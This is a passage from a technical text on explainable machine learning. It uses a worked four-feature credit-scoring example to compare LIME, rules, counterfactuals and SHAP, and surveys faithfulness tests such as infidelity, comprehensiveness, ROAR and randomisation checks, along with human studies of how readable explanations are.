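2. Make altered versions z′ by switching off a random number of components, chosen at random. Convert each z′ back into an input z that the model accepts, and record the prediction f(z).
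3. Weight each altered version by its closeness to the case: πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). D is a distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight fades.
4. From a family G of simple models, choose the g that minimises a loss for unfaithfulness plus a penalty for complexity:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Turning a feature off means different things for different types of data. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of LIME delete a word or replace it with a placeholder in text, fill a patch with an average colour in images, and replace an entry with a reference value or a random draw in tables.

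The penalty Ω might be the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models with at most K non-zero weights, so their penalty is zero up to K and infinite above it. This makes the exact minimum impractical to find, so their algorithm picks K features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits the weights by least squares. With 5,000 altered versions of the input, explaining a prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 decision trees and about ten minutes for a large image network.

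In the credit model, the features LIME selects can depend on the width σ. Suppose LIME fits a linear model with a constant term to the score, uses each of the sixteen on–off combinations once, and takes D to be straight-line distance. Delinquency and inquiries get weights of 3 and 2.5 at any width. History and utilisation each get 4p, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). This weight approaches 2, the Shapley value, when σ is very large, and 4, the effect of removing the feature, when σ is very small. If K is 2, LIME therefore selects delinquency and inquiries when σ is large, and history and utilisation when σ is small. Both fits are correct for their own σ, so a LIME explanation that omits σ doesn't state the range over which it holds.

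A linear g cannot express joint effects. The narrow fit implies that a longer history and lower utilisation would together take 8 points off the score, when they would take off only 4. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives another example, in which a neural network rated the sentence "This is not bad" as positive. LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although only the combination was responsible, so a reader could easily conclude that "bad" alone makes the network's rating more positive.

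The interpretable representation limits what LIME can explain. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, a list of present and absent patches can't explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image. And if the model's output is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no linear g will fit well. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the error on the altered versions can be used to estimate the fit, which the explanation could display. Knab and colleagues count poor fit among LIME's main known problems, along with altered versions that don't represent the model's behaviour near the case.

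### Rules and counterfactual inputs

A rule's conditions specify which inputs it applies to. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the two standard measures for rules known as anchors. Precision is the probability that an input meeting the conditions gets the same decision as the explained case. Coverage is the probability that a random input meets the conditions.

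In the population used above, the rule "short history and high utilisation" has a reach of 25% and a precision of 75%, since the lender approves the quarter of such applicants who have neither of the other marks. Adding "and a delinquency" raises precision to 100% and halves the reach. A rule can express a joint effect by requiring several conditions at once, but it doesn't show the effect's size or shape, and readers can't infer from it what happens to applicants who don't meet its conditions.

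A counterfactual explanation usually aims for the smallest change v that alters the decision:

minimise ‖v‖ subject to decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

If ‖v‖ counts the features changed, our applicant has two equally good answers, a longer history and lower utilisation. A true minimum implies that no smaller change would alter the decision. But Günther and colleagues note that practical algorithms only search nearby for some input with a different decision, and such an input is evidence about a single point. *RecourseBench* (2026), a comparison of these algorithms, measures how often the new input gets the desired decision, how many features change and by how much, because improving one of these can worsen another.

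A counterfactual describes a model's prediction at a single point, but people infer more from it. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whose bank tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She will probably assume that $15,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she has saved the money at 34, but neither follows from the counterfactual. Günther and colleagues want the provider, who can run the model, to check such assumptions and print the results on a card. Their example card is for a decision tree trained on German credit records, which rejects an applicant without savings but would approve one with 100 marks. The card also shows that larger savings work as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and that a new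 job or more dependants could change the decision.

| Form of explanation | Direction and size | Shape | Joint effects | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear coefficients | yes | straight lines only | no | all inputs |
| Curves of an additive model | yes | yes | no | all inputs |
| Partial dependence, accumulated local effects | on average | on average | in plots of pairs | the data as a whole |
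| LIME with a linear model | near the case | no | no | set by σ |
| Rule | no | no | as joint conditions | stated |
| Counterfactual input | for one change | no | within that change | one point, unless the provider adds more |
| Attribution | no | no | no | one case and one reference |

### Equal attributions, different models

The last row is fair even though an attribution has a sign and a magnitude for every feature, because these describe how the score came to differ from the score at the reference. For our applicant, with the featureless reference, the lender's model and the linear model above both have Shapley values of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. Integrated gradients also gives these numbers for both.

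| Change to the applicant | 4HU + 3D + 2.5Q | 2H + 2U + 3D + 2.5Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5, refused | 9.5, refused |
| Longer history | 5.5, approved | 7.5, refused |
| Lower utilisation | 5.5, approved | 7.5, refused |
| No delinquency | 6.5, refused | 6.5, refused |
| No recent inquiries | 7, refused | 7, refused |

Either of two single changes would get the applicant the loan in the lender's model, but no single change would in the linear model. The attributions are exactly right for both models, but they don't distinguish these two situations. A second list of attributions, calculated from a different reference, would help. If the reference is someone who has only high utilisation, history gets 4 points in the lender's model and 2 in the linear one.

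Wang and colleagues propose a requirement that would reveal the difference. Proportionality requires that removing features change the output in proportion to their attributions. The linear model's list meets this requirement, but the lender's doesn't, because history has a smaller attribution than delinquency (2 against 3) and a larger effect (4 against 3). But checking this requires running the model on changed inputs, and the applicant's question can already be answered from those runs.

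Another way to learn more from attributions is to plot one feature's attributions for many cases against its values. In an additive model, this plot reproduces the feature's own curve exactly, because each SHAP value equals the curve's height measured from its average. In other models, the plot can suggest the wrong direction of change in the prediction. In the paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues show such a plot for a model of heart disease. The attributions for age rise with age among one patient and the 50 most similar ones, but when they raised that patient's age and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell. The attributions of other features, perhaps including chest pain during exercise, can also shift with age, and the plot for age omits those shifts.

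### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, mentioned in the previous section and published in *PNAS* in January 2024, generalises examples of this kind. It concerns someone who sees only the attributions and must decide between two statements about a model's behaviour near an input, such as "a small increase in this feature raises the output" and "it lowers the output". Two rates measure how well they do: how often they accept the first statement when it is true, and how often they reject it when it is false, each for the least favourable model. Random guessing makes the two rates sum to 1. The theorem states that if the attribution method is additive and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are, no way of reading the attributions makes the sum exceed 1.

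It depends on two conditions. First, the possible models must be varied enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not limit its behaviour further away. This is true of functions made of many straight pieces, such as those that common neural networks compute. Second, the reference must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question.

As the previous section explained, two models can have the same attributions for an input even though a small change to that input moves their predictions in opposite directions. When a model is a sum of one-feature curves, SHAP and integrated gradients give each feature the rise in its own curve from the baseline to the input. That rise doesn't determine the curve's slope at the input, so the two models can respond in opposite directions to small changes in every feature.

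The two credit models show why the sum is 1. Suppose someone sees the list 2, 2, 3, 2.5 and is asked whether lower utilisation would bring approval. They answer "yes" with the same probability, r, for both models because the list is the same. The correct answer is "yes" for the lender's model and "no" for the linear one, so they are right with probability r about the first and 1 − r about the second.

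Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to finding changes that would reverse a decision and to detecting features that a model should not rely on. In their experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing at such tasks, so the failure is not limited to functions built for a proof.

Their remedy is to run the model on changed inputs, which requires someone to define the task first. For our applicant, a single run with U set to 0 is enough, and it gives 5.5. When there are too many possible changes to try them all, a random sample will do. Cheon and colleagues score each feature by the share of permitted changes to it that would lead to approval. If 500 random changes all fail, they can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of such changes would succeed. In the lender's model, history and utilisation score 1 and the other two features score 0, while in the linear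 version all four score 0. However, each set of runs answers only the question someone thought to ask, and a refused applicant usually cannot run the lender's model.

### How far the worst case matters in practice

A worst-case theorem proves that attributions can fail but doesn't show how often they do. Cheon and colleagues provide some evidence on this from ordinary lending data. For each refused applicant, they listed the four features with the highest SHAP values and checked whether changing any one of them alone could lead to approval. The table gives their results for logistic regression, as percentages of refused applicants.

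| Dataset | A single change could bring approval | SHAP list included such a feature | Same, after dropping features nobody can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 41.0 | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| German credit | 74.2 | 0.0 | 34.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4 | 53.2 | 66.9 |

Cheon and colleagues stress that 77.3% of the SHAP lists for the FICO data contained no useful feature. That figure slightly overstates SHAP's failure, because 59% of all applicants given a list had no useful feature to include. SHAP found one for just over half of the rest. It failed completely on the German data, but largely because it listed facts that applicants can't change, such as age.

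The theorem doesn't explain these failures either. Logistic regression is linear apart from a final conversion into a probability, so a feature's effect has the same direction everywhere. The lists failed because SHAP measures how far a feature has moved the score from the average, while applicants need to know whether changing that feature would move them across the threshold. Attributions can therefore mislead even when a model is too simple for the theorem to apply.

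For more complicated models, *VARSHAP* (2025) attributes the problem to SHAP's dependence on the model's behaviour far from the case, and proposes a variant based on how predictions vary nearby. But even a local explanation can be uninformative. Günther and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down which function the model could be, so that the remaining functions are less able to fit random labels. The gradient, though entirely local, is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a tiny, steep ripple at the case can give the gradient any value without affecting the output elsewhere. SHAP is informative for decision trees only if their depth is limited. Gradients become informative if they are not too steep overall and the provider also guarantees that they change slowly within a stated distance of the case.

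This standard is demanding in that even a counterfactual input counts as uninformative for arbitrary differentiable functions, although an applicant who makes exactly the described change, and nothing else, will get the loan. The result rules out conclusions about other inputs. Trained models are not arbitrary functions, but readers seldom know how smooth or simple a particular model is, and they can't find out from the attribution.

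The provider can test whether a plot of attributions shows how the prediction changes with an input. The explanation card for SHAP shows the result of such a test for age as a band around the plot. The band spans the smallest and largest changes in the prediction when age is varied in each of the 50 cases most similar to the patient. For one heart-disease prediction, the band was narrow enough that a doctor could read the plot as the effect of age. For the patient whose risk fell with age, the band was too wide for the plot to be read that way.

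Tests on language models have had similarly mixed results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP values for features inside a language model with the effect of switching those features off, on 100 sentences. In one set-up, values computed for each sentence agreed weakly with the direction of the effect (0.14), but averaging them across sentences lost this information and made the agreement negative (−0.31).

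Létoffé and colleagues conclude from the flaws of SHAP that researchers should reassess the most significant findings of the many publications that rely on it. That is reasonable for studies that used SHAP values to infer what would happen if a feature changed, unless they also ran the model on changed inputs. It is less convincing for studies that used the values only to divide the difference between a prediction and a stated reference among the features.

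## How can we check that an explanation is true of the model?

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful to how the model works. Suppose the lender told its refused applicant that their debts were too large for their income. Most people would believe this because lenders usually consider income, but this lender's model has no income feature. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for that judge.

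Some methods optimize explanations directly for plausibility. For example, a developer can train a text generator on explanations that people wrote and attach it to a classifier. The generator will produce similar explanations, but its training doesn't require them to describe what the classifier computes.

### Why readers cannot judge faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of explanations, because anyone who could tell that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Answer keys written by people can't establish faithfulness either. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets in which annotators had marked the passages that support the right answer to a question about a text. An explanation that picks out the same passages is plausible, but the model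 may have used other words to reach its answer.

Better decisions by users don't settle the matter either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the others, and make better decisions as a result, although every highlight was random. (Whether readers can predict the model's output from an explanation is a separate test, which a later section covers.)

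According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a useful check must be able to refute the explanation. To run such a check, researchers can derive a prediction about the model from the explanation, then run the model to see if the prediction is right. Few explanations will pass every such check, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and a critic can always find an input where the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, instead of asking whether it is faithful in general.

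### Three kinds of test

One kind of test checks whether the attributions predict changes in the score. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, draw a change I at random from a chosen distribution, subtract it from the input, and compare the predicted fall in the score with the actual one:

infidelity(φ) = E_I [ ( I·φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

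Here I·φ is the sum of each feature's change times its attribution. A lower score is better, and zero means every prediction was exact.

An explanation's infidelity depends on the distribution of changes. Take two lists for the refused applicant, the Shapley values (2, 2, 3, 2.5) and the removal effects (4, 4, 3, 2.5). If the change I removes one of the four features at random, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 2 and the removal effects have an infidelity of 0. If I always removes all four features at once, the Shapley values add up to the actual fall of 9.5 and have an infidelity of 0, while the removal effects add up to 13.5 and have an infidelity of 16. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the gradient has the lowest possible infidelity for tiny changes to single features, the removal effects for removing one feature at a time, and the Shapley values for a particular distribution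 over sets of removed features.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, ask for less. They remove many sets S of a fixed size and correlate the attributions with the falls in the score:

faithfulness(φ) = corr over S [ Σ φᵢ for i in S, f(x) − f(x without S) ]

For the applicant's Shapley values, this correlation is −0.75 when we remove one feature at a time, 0.45 when we remove pairs and 0.95 when we remove sets of three. The first figure is negative because history and utilisation have the smallest attributions but the largest effects when removed alone. A developer who reported only the 0.95 would make the attributions look almost perfect.

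The other two kinds of test apply to a set R of named factors and ignore any numbers attached to them. DeYoung and colleagues define both:

comprehensiveness(R) = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency(R) = f(x) − f(x with only R)

Removing the named factors should lower the score a lot if the model relied on them, so high comprehensiveness is good. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because keeping only the named factors should preserve the score if they are enough to support the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues use the probability of the predicted class as f. This table uses the credit score instead and gives the results for explanations that name two factors. Replacing history with utilisation in the first two rows would not change the numbers.

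| Factors named | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Score with only them | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, delinquency | 2.5 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |
| History, inquiries | 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Delinquency, inquiries | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| History, utilisation | 5.5 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

Comprehensiveness is highest for history and delinquency, while sufficiency is highest for delinquency and inquiries. Removing history alone cancels the 4 points that history and utilisation add jointly, so also naming utilisation doesn't raise comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is tested by keeping only the named factors, and history adds nothing to the score without utilisation, so naming only one of the two doesn't raise sufficiency. The pair of history and utilisation ranks last in comprehensiveness, even though the lender refuses only applicants who have both marks.

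A test based on the lender's decision would not separate the pairs, because the applicant would get the loan if we removed any two factors and also if we kept only two.

### Why the tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues construct a four-feature model in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each favour a different explanation of the same prediction.

| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
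|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The model is ordinary, since switching a feature on never lowers its score. For the last two columns, the named factors in the test are the two features with the highest attributions.

According to Shanklin and colleagues, every test of this sort involves three choices: which changed inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They write this as

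Faith(e) = A [ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

where e is the explanation, ν generates the comparisons ω, ℓ rates the model's response to each one, and A combines the ratings, usually by averaging. They rebuild eight published tests in this form and show that each rebuilt test ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

| Test | Comparison | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
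| Infidelity | make random changes | the score moves as the attributions predict | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | reset random sets of a fixed size | larger attributions go with larger falls | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | remove the named features | the score falls | one comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | disturb the top-ranked features, a few more each time | the score falls | average |
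| Prediction gap, important features | add noise to the top-ranked features | the score moves in either direction | average |
| Sufficiency | keep only the named features | the score stays high | one comparison |
| Insertion | restore the top-ranked features, a few more each time | the score is high | average |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | add noise to the remaining features | the score stays put | average |

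Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single, incompletely specified requirement. All eight tests compare a claim about the model with the model's scores, but an explanation doesn't determine which claim to test. "Delinquency and inquiries" could mean that the score depends on these two factors or that these two are enough to support it. In the credit model, the pair does well on the second reading and less well on the first. The reading must be chosen according to the explanation's use. Shanklin and colleagues work through one such use, the reasons US lenders must give refused applicants, which a later section covers.

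Many researchers instead treat the tests as noisy measures of one thing. Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found only weak agreement among several popular faithfulness metrics about which methods are best, and that some of the metrics depend heavily on settings their inventors did not document. They advise researchers to use several tests and report the disagreements. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, partly attributes inconsistent results to the tests themselves. It cites Poppi and colleagues, who found that an absurd attribution called Fake-CAM scored better than leading methods on existing metrics. If the tests are noisy measures of one thing, they should gradually come to agree as they improve.

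The credit model is evidence that noise doesn't explain every disagreement between tests. It has sixteen possible inputs and a known formula, so the numbers in the table of pairs contain no measurement error, yet different pairs still come out best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Averaging the two scores would hide the fact that they measure different things. But some disagreements do seem to be measurement problems. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that results can depend on the size of the image patches a tester alters and what replaces them. A doctor is unlikely to want a heatmap that is faithful only for patches of one size. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that a choice such as the reference input may be part of the claim in one setting and a technicality in another.

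Their framework judges explanations only by the model's scores. If the lender replaced 4·H·U with 4 times the smaller of H and U, every applicant would get the same score, and a test that switches features on or off could not detect the difference. Someone who wants to know which calculation the program performs has to look inside it.

### Inputs unlike the training data

All sixteen of the lender's possible applicants could exist. But removing words from a sentence or pixels from a photograph, like filling in correlated features independently, usually produces an input unlike anything in the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give an extreme example. Someone trains a language model to judge whether single words are positive or negative, then tests an explanation by replacing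 the word with a placeholder. The placeholder was never in the training data, so the model's output for it depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers that set its initial weights. Every importance score in the test uses that output, so the scores mostly don't reflect what the model learned from data, though readers expect them to.

They address this by including such inputs in training. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and made the models much less erratic when words were missing. The tester can then check explanations of the same model that will be used, but an auditor who receives a finished model can't apply this remedy.

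An auditor can try to make the altered inputs more realistic. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills the removed parts of a photograph by inpainting, in which an image generator draws something that fits the surroundings. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the input without the content that the explanation identified, and compares the effect with that of deleting an equal amount of content at random. Realistic filling can undo the removal, because a generator given the rest of a cat may draw the missing ear back in.

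Once a test is fixed, a computer can search for the explanation that does best on it. Hase and colleagues compared methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, with equal computing budgets and found that only their own search procedure consistently beat random search at finding words with good sufficiency and comprehensiveness. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) similarly optimises attributions of image classifiers for insertion and deletion scores, and evaluates them with two ways of altering the image because the choice could affect the result. An explanation found this way is good evidence for the claim that the test checks, as long as the altered inputs are reasonable, but it may be a poor answer to any other question.

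### Retraining after removal

An influential early response to unrealistic inputs was to retrain the model on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. It uses an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. A better ranking should make accuracy fall further.

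Hooker and colleagues made a strong case for retraining. When they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in each image, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar inputs and not from lost information. They also used an artificial dataset in which only four of the 16 features were informative, and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Accuracy fell early without retraining, as if the useless features mattered, but with retraining it held until they began removing informative features. On real photographs, the gradient, integrated gradients and a method called guided backpropagation did no better under ROAR than a random ranking of pixels.

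But the retrained network is a different model from the one that needs explaining, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledged and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) stresses. If the lender's data include an unused copy of utilisation, as in the earlier example, a model retrained without utilisation can use the copy and lose no accuracy. Utilisation would then seem unimportant, although the lender's actual model relies on it.

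A second problem is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the label. A bird-shaped hole still shows that there was a bird. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how a retrained network learns to predict the label from such holes, and how ROAD, a successor to ROAR, fills them with noisy estimates that make their shape hard to detect.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found a flaw in both procedures in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They blurred attribution maps without using the model or the image, so the blurring could not add information about the model. It still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. The tests seem to favour removing solid blocks. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71% when half the pixels were erased at random, but 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was erased.

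They also prove that an attribution can improve its ROAR result while losing all information about the model, so a good result is weak evidence of faithfulness. In their example, the label equals the first of two yes-or-no features. An attribution that always names the first feature does better than one that changes with the model, because removing anything that predicts the label improves the result.

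### Randomising the model

If an explanation of the refusal stayed the same after someone replaced the weights in the lender's model with random numbers, it could hardly have been describing the original weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in two tests of heatmaps. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The second trains a network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

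The gradient and a method called Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation barely changed, no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model. Such heatmaps look right because they trace the object's outlines, so inspection by eye is a poor test. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Its heatmaps still showed the bird in the picture after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the attributions no longer matched the originals.

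Later work undermined the use of these tests to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that pure noise scores almost perfectly, since one noisy picture never resembles another. A faithful heatmap should sometimes stay similar after randomisation. If a network's lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake remains irrelevant to the output even when the layers above are randomised. Guided backpropagation, which did badly on randomisation, clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.

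Whether guided backpropagation fails the randomisation test depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the modified test. Randomisation can still expose a method that ignores the model, but a failure needs further checking. Passing shows only that the explanation changes when the model does.

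### Models with planted factors

A more direct check is to build a test case whose right answer is known. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines the right answer as the features that influence the model's prediction, not those that determine the label in the data. The two can differ because the model may have learned something other than the pattern the designer put in the data.

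*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by using small models whose formulas its designers specified. Its correct attributions still depend on a reference input, which is zero unless stated otherwise. Designers who know the formula must still choose what to measure. If they added the lender's model to such a collection, they would have to decide whether the correct value for history is 2 or 4.

If the model is trained, the tester has to show that the model learned the planted rule. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses artificial images in which the background is unrelated to the label and changes between training and testing. Its models are about 99% accurate, so they presumably rely on the object. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) plants rules in the instructions for language models and measures how often each model follows them. The larger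 models did so in 88.4% to 96.5% of cases. In the remaining cases, an explanation can't be checked against the planted rule, because the model didn't follow it.

That benchmark also includes a case where removal effects undercount features that can substitute for each other. A patient had both continuous seizures and signs of shock, and either was enough for the model to rate the case as needing immediate care. Removing single words underestimated the effect of one of the two, while methods that remove words in groups, such as the Shapley value, recovered both.

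Results on planted factors vary. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* made a known edit to each of 100 sentences and tested whether SHAP ranked the affected features inside a language model above others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 when the edit inserted something and 0.52 when it removed something. *Feature salience* added watermarks to photographs of cats and dogs. In one version of the training data the watermark predicted the animal, in another it did not, and in a third it was absent. The watermark's importance in the explanations depended more on how visible it was than on whether it predicted the animal.

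*AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods on artificial tables of data and found that none was best under all conditions. It recommends that software for automated decisions let users choose the method and show them how accurate each was in tests, instead of using one by convention.

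## How short and simple should an explanation be?

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) asks for descriptions that are simple enough for a person to understand and that use a vocabulary the person knows. It reports that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations on each image, which is more than any reader could follow.

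### Measures of complexity

Most measures of complexity count parts, such as the factors in a list, the conditions in a rule, the lines in a set of rules, or the depth or number of leaves of a decision tree. These counts are hard to compare across different forms of explanation. For example, the lender's decisions can be written as one rule with four conditions (short history, high utilisation, and either a delinquency or many inquiries), two rules with three conditions each, or a tree with five leaves and a depth of four. As a stand-in for readability, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, use sparsity in linear models and size in trees, but they don't compare readability between the two because they see no objective way to do it.

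For attributions, a common measure is how evenly they spread over the features. Let pᵢ be feature i's share of the total, ignoring signs:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ |φⱼ|

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of features. For the refused applicant's Shapley values (2, 2, 3 and 2.5), this number is 3.94, close to the maximum of 4. The false list that assigns all 9.5 points to inquiries gets 1, the best possible score for simplicity.

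An explanation with few factors is no use if the reader doesn't understand them. "Coordinate 212 of the word vector was high" contains only one factor, but most people would need a list of actual words instead. Grouping factors into larger units can also make an explanation shorter. The psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but that one item can be a familiar chunk, so CIAFBINSA is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Similarly, the lender could define "stretched newcomer" as an applicant with a short history and high utilisation, and then use the phrase in its rules.

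### What slows readers down

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested whether such definitions help. They gave people sets of rules that supposedly predicted which foods an alien would like or which medicines would treat it. Participants had no prior knowledge of aliens, so they had to rely on the rules. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer report, gives an example in which an alien that is calm, or nodding when it is sunny, should get either spices or vegetables and grains.

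Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept the 367 who met their criteria, which mainly required answering a set of practice questions correctly. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check a proposed one, or decide whether changing one observation would affect whether the proposal was right. The table shows the estimated extra time per correct answer, in seconds.

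| Added complexity | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line of rules | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each rule's output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of a relevant feature | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Concepts had the clearest effect. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the conditions each time than when the rules named a concept once and reused the name. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. A new name may be one more thing to look up, although a name that readers already know, or that the rules use often, might still help. Length had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two settings, and repetition in neither.

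None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed. But people made more mistakes when deciding whether a change would alter a recommendation than when predicting one, even though they could see all the rules. Deciding this also took 9 to 21 seconds longer.

Shorter explanations are not always better. Lage and colleagues cite studies in which people found larger models easier to understand, and a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which coverage was important for forming an accurate picture of a recommendation system.

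### Pricing apartments with a visible or hidden model

Developers often assume that a short, visible model will help people make decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, and registered their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

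price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version used these two features and six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the coefficients and others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment and, with one exception described below, the same rounded prediction, so only the presentation differed.

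In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. A comparison group had no model. The last two apartments were unusual. One was a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms, and the two versions of the model gave different predictions for it, both far too high. The other was an invented 726-square-foot one-bedroom with three bathrooms, which the short formula prices at $1,516,000.

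People who saw the two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions than the other three groups (t = −12.06, p < 0.001). But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature version (p = 0.5). The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference between these two groups, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. People with a model made better estimates than those without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's predictions.

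People who saw the model's coefficients did worse on the three-bathroom apartment, staying closer to the inflated prediction than people who didn't see them (p = 0.003). The later experiments were designed to find out why.

| Experiment | People | What was new | Visible two-feature model easier to predict? | Followed more closely? | Effect of visibility on correcting large mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
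| 1 | 1,250 | – | yes | no | harmful on one of two apartments |
| 2 | 750 | prices cut to a tenth | yes | no | harmful on one of two apartments |
| 3 | 1,000 | own estimates before seeing the model | not tested | no | none found |
| 4 | 800 | a warning about unusual apartments, for half of the people | not tested | not tested | harmful without the warning, none found with it |

The second experiment ruled out unfamiliarity with New York prices as the cause. In the third, people estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model, and the harm disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and that guessing the model's prediction had anchored them on a high figure. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, and seeing the coefficients still did harm unless a message pointed out the unusual combination.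 This suggests that distraction was at least part of the cause.

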